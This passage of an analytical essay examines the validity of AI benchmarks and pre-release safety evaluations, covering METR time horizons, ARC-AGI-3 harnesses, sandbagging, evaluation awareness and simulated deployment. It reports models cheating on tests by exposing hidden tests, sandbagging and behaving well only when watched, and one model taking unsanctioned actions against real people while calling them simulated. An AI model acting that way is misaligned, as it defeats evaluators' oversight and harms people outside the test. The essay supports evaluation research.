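Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with the AI model and the task as opponents. The horizon for 80 per cent success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 8 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is 2 hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is 0.5.

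In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the mistake had exaggerated their horizons. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The same post examines other choices that affect the result. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If it had done better and solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours. This is because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and move its 50 per cent point towards longer tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes,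 mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, according to METR (2026). In the March analysis, about 80 per cent of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. METR's confidence intervals don't include this error. In a January note by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. In May METR added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

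A different problem arose in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
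|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The rule for scoring cheating can make a large difference to a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its horizon could therefore be shorter than, equal to or longer than 16 hours.

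Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without the loophole. The standard rule treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Leaving out the attempts that used a loophole assumes that the model would have done about as well on these tasks as on similar ones, and it left METR with no data for several long tasks. METR could test these assumptions by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

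### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize gave every model the same simple harness so that differences in score would come from the models.

In July 2026 OpenAI questioned this assumption because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent, although it had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score partly to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of what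 came before. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect when it tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the setting with no extra reasoning.

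ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain.

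### When faults come to light

People may find faults in a benchmark mainly when models approach its maximum score. Both SWE-bench audits fit this idea, since the best scores were close to 80 per cent. METR's experience also fits, because its choice of curve matters most for models whose horizons are near the length of its longest tasks, and METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated in a February progress report.

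Faults in benchmarks are sometimes found before models score well. OpenAI found the problem with ARC-AGI-3's harness at a score of 7.8 per cent. Epoch made its early repairs to FrontierMath while most models still couldn't solve the hardest problems. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19 per cent on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest set.

A better explanation for several of these cases is that people look for a fault when a score conflicts with what they expect, such as when scores stall near the ceiling or a model that does well elsewhere scores very low. Better tools probably helped too. Epoch's large review and OpenAI's audit of Pro both used AI, and OpenAI says such flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. The two causes can't be separated in these cases, because stronger models both approach the ceiling and make better auditors.

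If surprise prompts audits, faults that inflate scores are likely to last longer, because everyone expects scores to rise. A developer also has more reason to investigate its own low scores than its high ones. OpenAI began with failed tasks in its audit of Verified and with a poor result in its work on ARC-AGI-3. METR's correction lowered the results, but METR doesn't sell models. Auditors could reduce the imbalance with little extra work by examining a random sample of passes as well as failures.

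### What the repairs left in place

| Test | Changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The tasks, twice | Ability is the share of tasks whose hidden tests the code passes |
| FrontierMath | Problems, answers and the text limit | Ability is the share of answers that match the key |
| Time horizon | The set of tasks and the fitting procedure | Ability is the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete |
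| ARC-AGI-3 | A second harness | Ability is efficiency at solving the games |

In all four cases, people changed the items, the harness or the statistics but continued to equate ability with tasks solved. In Lakatos's terms, that assumption resembles a hard core, and the repairs changed only the protective belt around it. None of the repairs addressed construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure.

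METR has tested part of this assumption. It reports that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. METR kept the automatic checks in its main measure and discloses this limit. Automatic checks are reasonable for following a trend, but an eight-hour horizon measured with them doesn't show that a model can replace a professional for a working day.

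METR and ARC Prize made a more modest change by reporting several results. METR declined to choose one horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize attributes each score to a model and its harness together. Both still count solved tasks, but they no longer present one number as the model's ability.

Some users dropped a benchmark outright. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified and then Pro, but each time it called for better benchmarks rather than a different way of judging coding ability.

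### Whether the repairs predicted anything new

The repair of ARC-AGI-3 best meets Lakatos's standard that a repair should lead to new predictions, some of which come true. If lost memory was holding models back, restoring it should raise their scores. It did in OpenAI's experiment, and again when ARC Prize tested a newer model. ARC Prize also reported that it had wrongly expected AI to need more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels.

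METR's correction of the slope penalty fixed a plain error and led to no new predictions. But its author also tested alternative curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR's standard method did, adds more noise than information.

The rise in FrontierMath scores is weaker evidence that its repair worked, because removing impossible problems raises scores even if other errors remain. But mathematicians can check the corrected answers without relying on model scores. Epoch could also have new reviewers examine a random sample of the second version, as it did in 2024, and see whether they find fewer errors than before.

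SWE-bench has the poorest record of repair. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to contain only sound tasks, but the 2026 audit showed that it didn't. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, partly because it had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete original fix. But about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks turned out to be broken, often for the same reasons as in Verified. Both repairs still took tasks and tests from the history of software projects, where developers write tests to check one particular change rather than every correct solution.

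OpenAI now blames this practice and wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This diagnosis is better than the earlier ones because it implies that purpose-built benchmarks will have fewer broken tasks, which an audit could check. FrontierMath gives some reason for doubt, since 42 per cent of its problems needed correcting or removing even though experts wrote them specifically to test AI.

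## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

A developer who clears a model for release expects it to behave with millions of users much as it did in tests. Developers run two main kinds of safety evaluation before release. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Propensity evaluations test whether it would do something harmful without being told to, such as sabotaging a user's work.

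### What a safety evaluation assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test for dangerous capabilities. They list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to complete those tasks. If it succeeds, they hold the model back or add precautions. If it fails, they assume it is probably safe to release. That conclusion is justified only if the list of threats is complete, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation has drawn out the model's full ability.

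A proxy task is valid here only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real task. Suppose a developer tests for the ability to commit fraud by checking whether a model can write convincing emails. A model that writes clumsy emails but is persuasive on the phone would seem safe.

How hard these assumptions are to justify depends on who might cause the harm.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a system acting on its own |
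|---|---|---|
| Complete list of threats | Evaluators must find every route that attackers would find | The system may find routes that no person has thought of |
| Valid proxy tasks | Evaluators must understand the threats as well as attackers do | The system may succeed without the skill that the proxy measures |
| Adequate elicitation | Evaluators must get as much out of the model as attackers could | Evaluators must get close to the model's true limit |

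Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could, with enough effort, justify the assumptions about misuse, because evaluators only have to outdo attackers and can work with versions of the model that have had no safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions about systems acting on their own.

Developers also test current models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They have to assume that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. Suppose a developer tests each time the computing power used in training doubles. If the dangerous ability appears with only 50 per cent more computing power than the warning sign did, both could appear between the same two tests.

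Every test of behaviour also assumes that the model isn't gaming it. A model might underperform on purpose in a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well in a propensity evaluation because somebody is watching. Developers can partly protect capability evaluations by training the model on the task first. If a model is answering chemistry questions wrongly on purpose, training it on similar questions with correct answers should raise its score. This works less well when nobody can supply correct answers and training relies on trial and error, because a model that never attempts the task produces nothing to reward. Training doesn't protect propensity evaluations, because developers who train a model to behave well in a test can no longer observe what it would have done by default.

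### Why tests set no upper limit on ability

A model that completes a task clearly can do it under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different approach. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. The Naptime project then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71 per cent in one attempt and 100 per cent in several. GPT-4 Turbo is old, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose for a similar reason in 2026.

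Repeating a test doesn't show what a model could do with better tools or instructions. If a model fails all of 1,000 independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only on the same kind of task with the same tools and instructions.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This is right about a single test, but repeated failures can be stronger evidence. If several skilled teams try different tools, train the model on the task and still can't elicit the capability, it is probably either missing or very hard to draw out. That may be enough reassurance about misuse, but not about a system acting on its own, which might use capabilities that no evaluator found.

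### Aligned systems and merely compliant ones

Propensity evaluations face an additional problem, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls normative indistinguishability. An aligned system behaves well everywhere, while a merely compliant one behaves well in tests and may not elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro proves that test results can't separate the two under these premises:

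- Evaluators observe the system in only a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour can depend on signals that tend to accompany tests, such as the wording of its instructions.
- At least two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently in others.

Test results depend only on what a system does in the tested situations. If two systems behave identically there, each possible result has the same probability for both, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. This argument resembles the one about rewards that preference data can't identify, except that here the system can also respond to the test itself.

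A critic can hardly deny that testing is finite. She could doubt that a particular model's behaviour depends on signs of a test, but the proof doesn't need this premise, since two systems could differ in untested situations for any reason. The premise most open to dispute is that both systems are possible. Such a pair always exists on paper, so the premise comes close to stating the conclusion. The critic would argue that training is unlikely to produce the merely compliant system. Santos-Grueiro leaves room for this reply by presenting the result as conditional and noting that it assumes nothing besides the tests determines how the system behaves outside them.

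Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her system is aligned, a 9 per cent chance that it is openly harmful and would fail the tests, and a 1 per cent chance that it is merely compliant and would pass them. If it passes, she can rule out the openly harmful case, and the chance that it is aligned rises to 98.9 per cent, so the tests were worth running. But the odds of aligned against merely compliant are still 90 to 1, and more tests of the same kind won't change them. She needs other evidence, such as how training shapes behaviour, what happens inside the system, or what it does in real use.

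Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem by simulating agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, and another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In use, the failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent.

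Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new requests it always gave the right label. When the announcements were worded differently, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of cases and no valid label in two thirds. The experiment shows that someone can train a model to behave differently under test, though this one depended on exact wording. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model.

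The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and I is how much information the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If the model's only cue correctly indicates whether it is in a test 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 (in natural-logarithm units), and V can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the cues always reveal whether it is in a test, the formula sets no useful limit on V. Evaluators can therefore limit the difference in behaviour by making tests hard to distinguish from real use.

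### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's work with the outside evaluator Apollo Research, documents its growth in OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, before any safety training. Researchers gave versions of the model from this period scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by falsifying a log, and checked its written reasoning. The share of samples in which the model reasoned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no alignment scenarios. On difficult engineering tests, the share stayed at zero.

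OpenAI also tracked metagaming, its term for the broader habit of reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the task. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. But between this stage and o3's release, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples in the log scenario, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

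Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In many of the scenarios, o3 kept misbehaving at a high rate while its metagaming increased. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being in a test could increase its covert actions. Some of a model's good behaviour in such tests may therefore depend on the model recognising them.

Outside evaluators still encountered this problem in 2026. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop doesn't show that the newer model recognises fewer tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all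 six models it examined. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The evaluator withheld a conclusion when an assumption behind it failed, much as Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend.

Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

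These figures depend on how researchers ask. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The figures also depend on which model wrote the transcript, since all the judges rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues propose corrections for both effects, but they could not test whether the models answered honestly. A model that was hiding its ability to recognise tests could hide it here too, so this check for gaming partly assumes that no gaming occurs.

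### A simulated research assistant

If models recognise tests by unrealistic details, evaluators can make those details more realistic. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and wrote the output of the tools, which were modelled on those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

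To check the simulation's realism, they summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed the Claude models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. They did not include GPT-5 in this comparison. The result is harder to interpret because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, given Li and colleagues' finding about who wrote a transcript.

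However, every Claude model rated the transcript as more test-like than real use when the simulated assistant had a chance to commit sabotage. Model outputs often described the situation as unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool, from awareness that comes from the task. Better software can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because people rarely give current models such high-stakes work. This second kind would matter less if real use contained the same tasks, since a model would then be just as likely to treat real use as a test.

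Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their test scenarios. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every case in the sample a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. Their result is good evidence about these scenarios, but weaker evidence about what the models would do when they are sure the work is real.

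### Comparing a forecast with real use

The most direct way to find out whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use is to predict how often a model will misbehave after release, then count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next answer. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. After release, the same grader counted them in the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

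Starting from real conversations made the tests much harder to recognise. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled simulated conversations as evaluations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

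Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those tests. But Williams and colleagues had also preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat assuming no change from the previous model, and the data did not support it. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed.

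The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer its real conversations again in the simulation. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The simulation's fidelity is an auxiliary assumption that the researchers could test separately and then improve.

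The method can forecast common misbehaviour but not rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million will miss it about nine times out of ten. The forecast also depends on the grader, which relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. The study left out business customers, users of OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with attached files, so the error rates may not apply to them.

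Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. An outside evaluator could make rough forecasts for several companies' models, but would still need the companies' data to check them.

### Test environments that are not sealed

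Evaluators usually assume that whatever a model does during a test stays inside the test, but this assumption failed in 2026. They rely on it to protect other people and to justify giving a model dangerous tasks.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations with internet access and without the developers' usual safeguards. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that models took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs, some of which reached real people outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so the only barrier was the expectation that they would keep to the assigned task. Some instructions were faulty, but AISI says this doesn't fully explain the actions, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

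UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, in the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly stated that the real people it was targeting were simulated parts of the evaluation. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model recognises a test and behaves better, but here a model mistook real people for part of a test and behaved worse. The incident gives evaluators a reason not to dismiss misbehaviour in a simulation when the model correctly states that nothing is real, because a model can make the same judgement when it is wrong.

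For the follow-up, AISI tested a range of models in a full simulation of the situation, where they could do no real harm. Evaluators can check before a run whether a test environment is sealed by looking at what the model can reach, but sealing it can make the test less realistic. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with coding agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools. They had a language model imitate the tools' replies, and gave that model copies of the code, records of past replies and read-only access to some services. These aids raised the rate at which another model failed to pick out the real session from 11.6 per cent to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

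### Declaring the assumptions

Developers increasingly present test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind such an argument and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions very probably hold. Developers would publish the list unless doing so would be dangerous, for example by alerting attackers to a new threat.

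The requirement to list assumptions is easy to defend because it lets readers judge how much a finding supports each claim. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, which supports the claim that the tested models did not sabotage research in the test scenarios. Concluding that the models won't sabotage research at an AI company also requires assuming that they don't reserve sabotage for situations they assess as safe from detection.

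The requirement to stop is more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about systems acting on their own, so their rule would halt development of high-risk systems of this kind whatever the tests found. Supporters can argue that the developer should bear the burden of proof, but this is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which better tests alone would not settle.

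Some researchers already follow the first part of the proposal voluntarily. Souly and colleagues list what their evaluation could have missed. Williams and colleagues registered hypotheses in advance and published the one that failed. They also suggest that developers report their forecasts and the later results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's results together with how easily models recognise the test. None of the three papers makes a model's release depend on whether its assumptions are justified.
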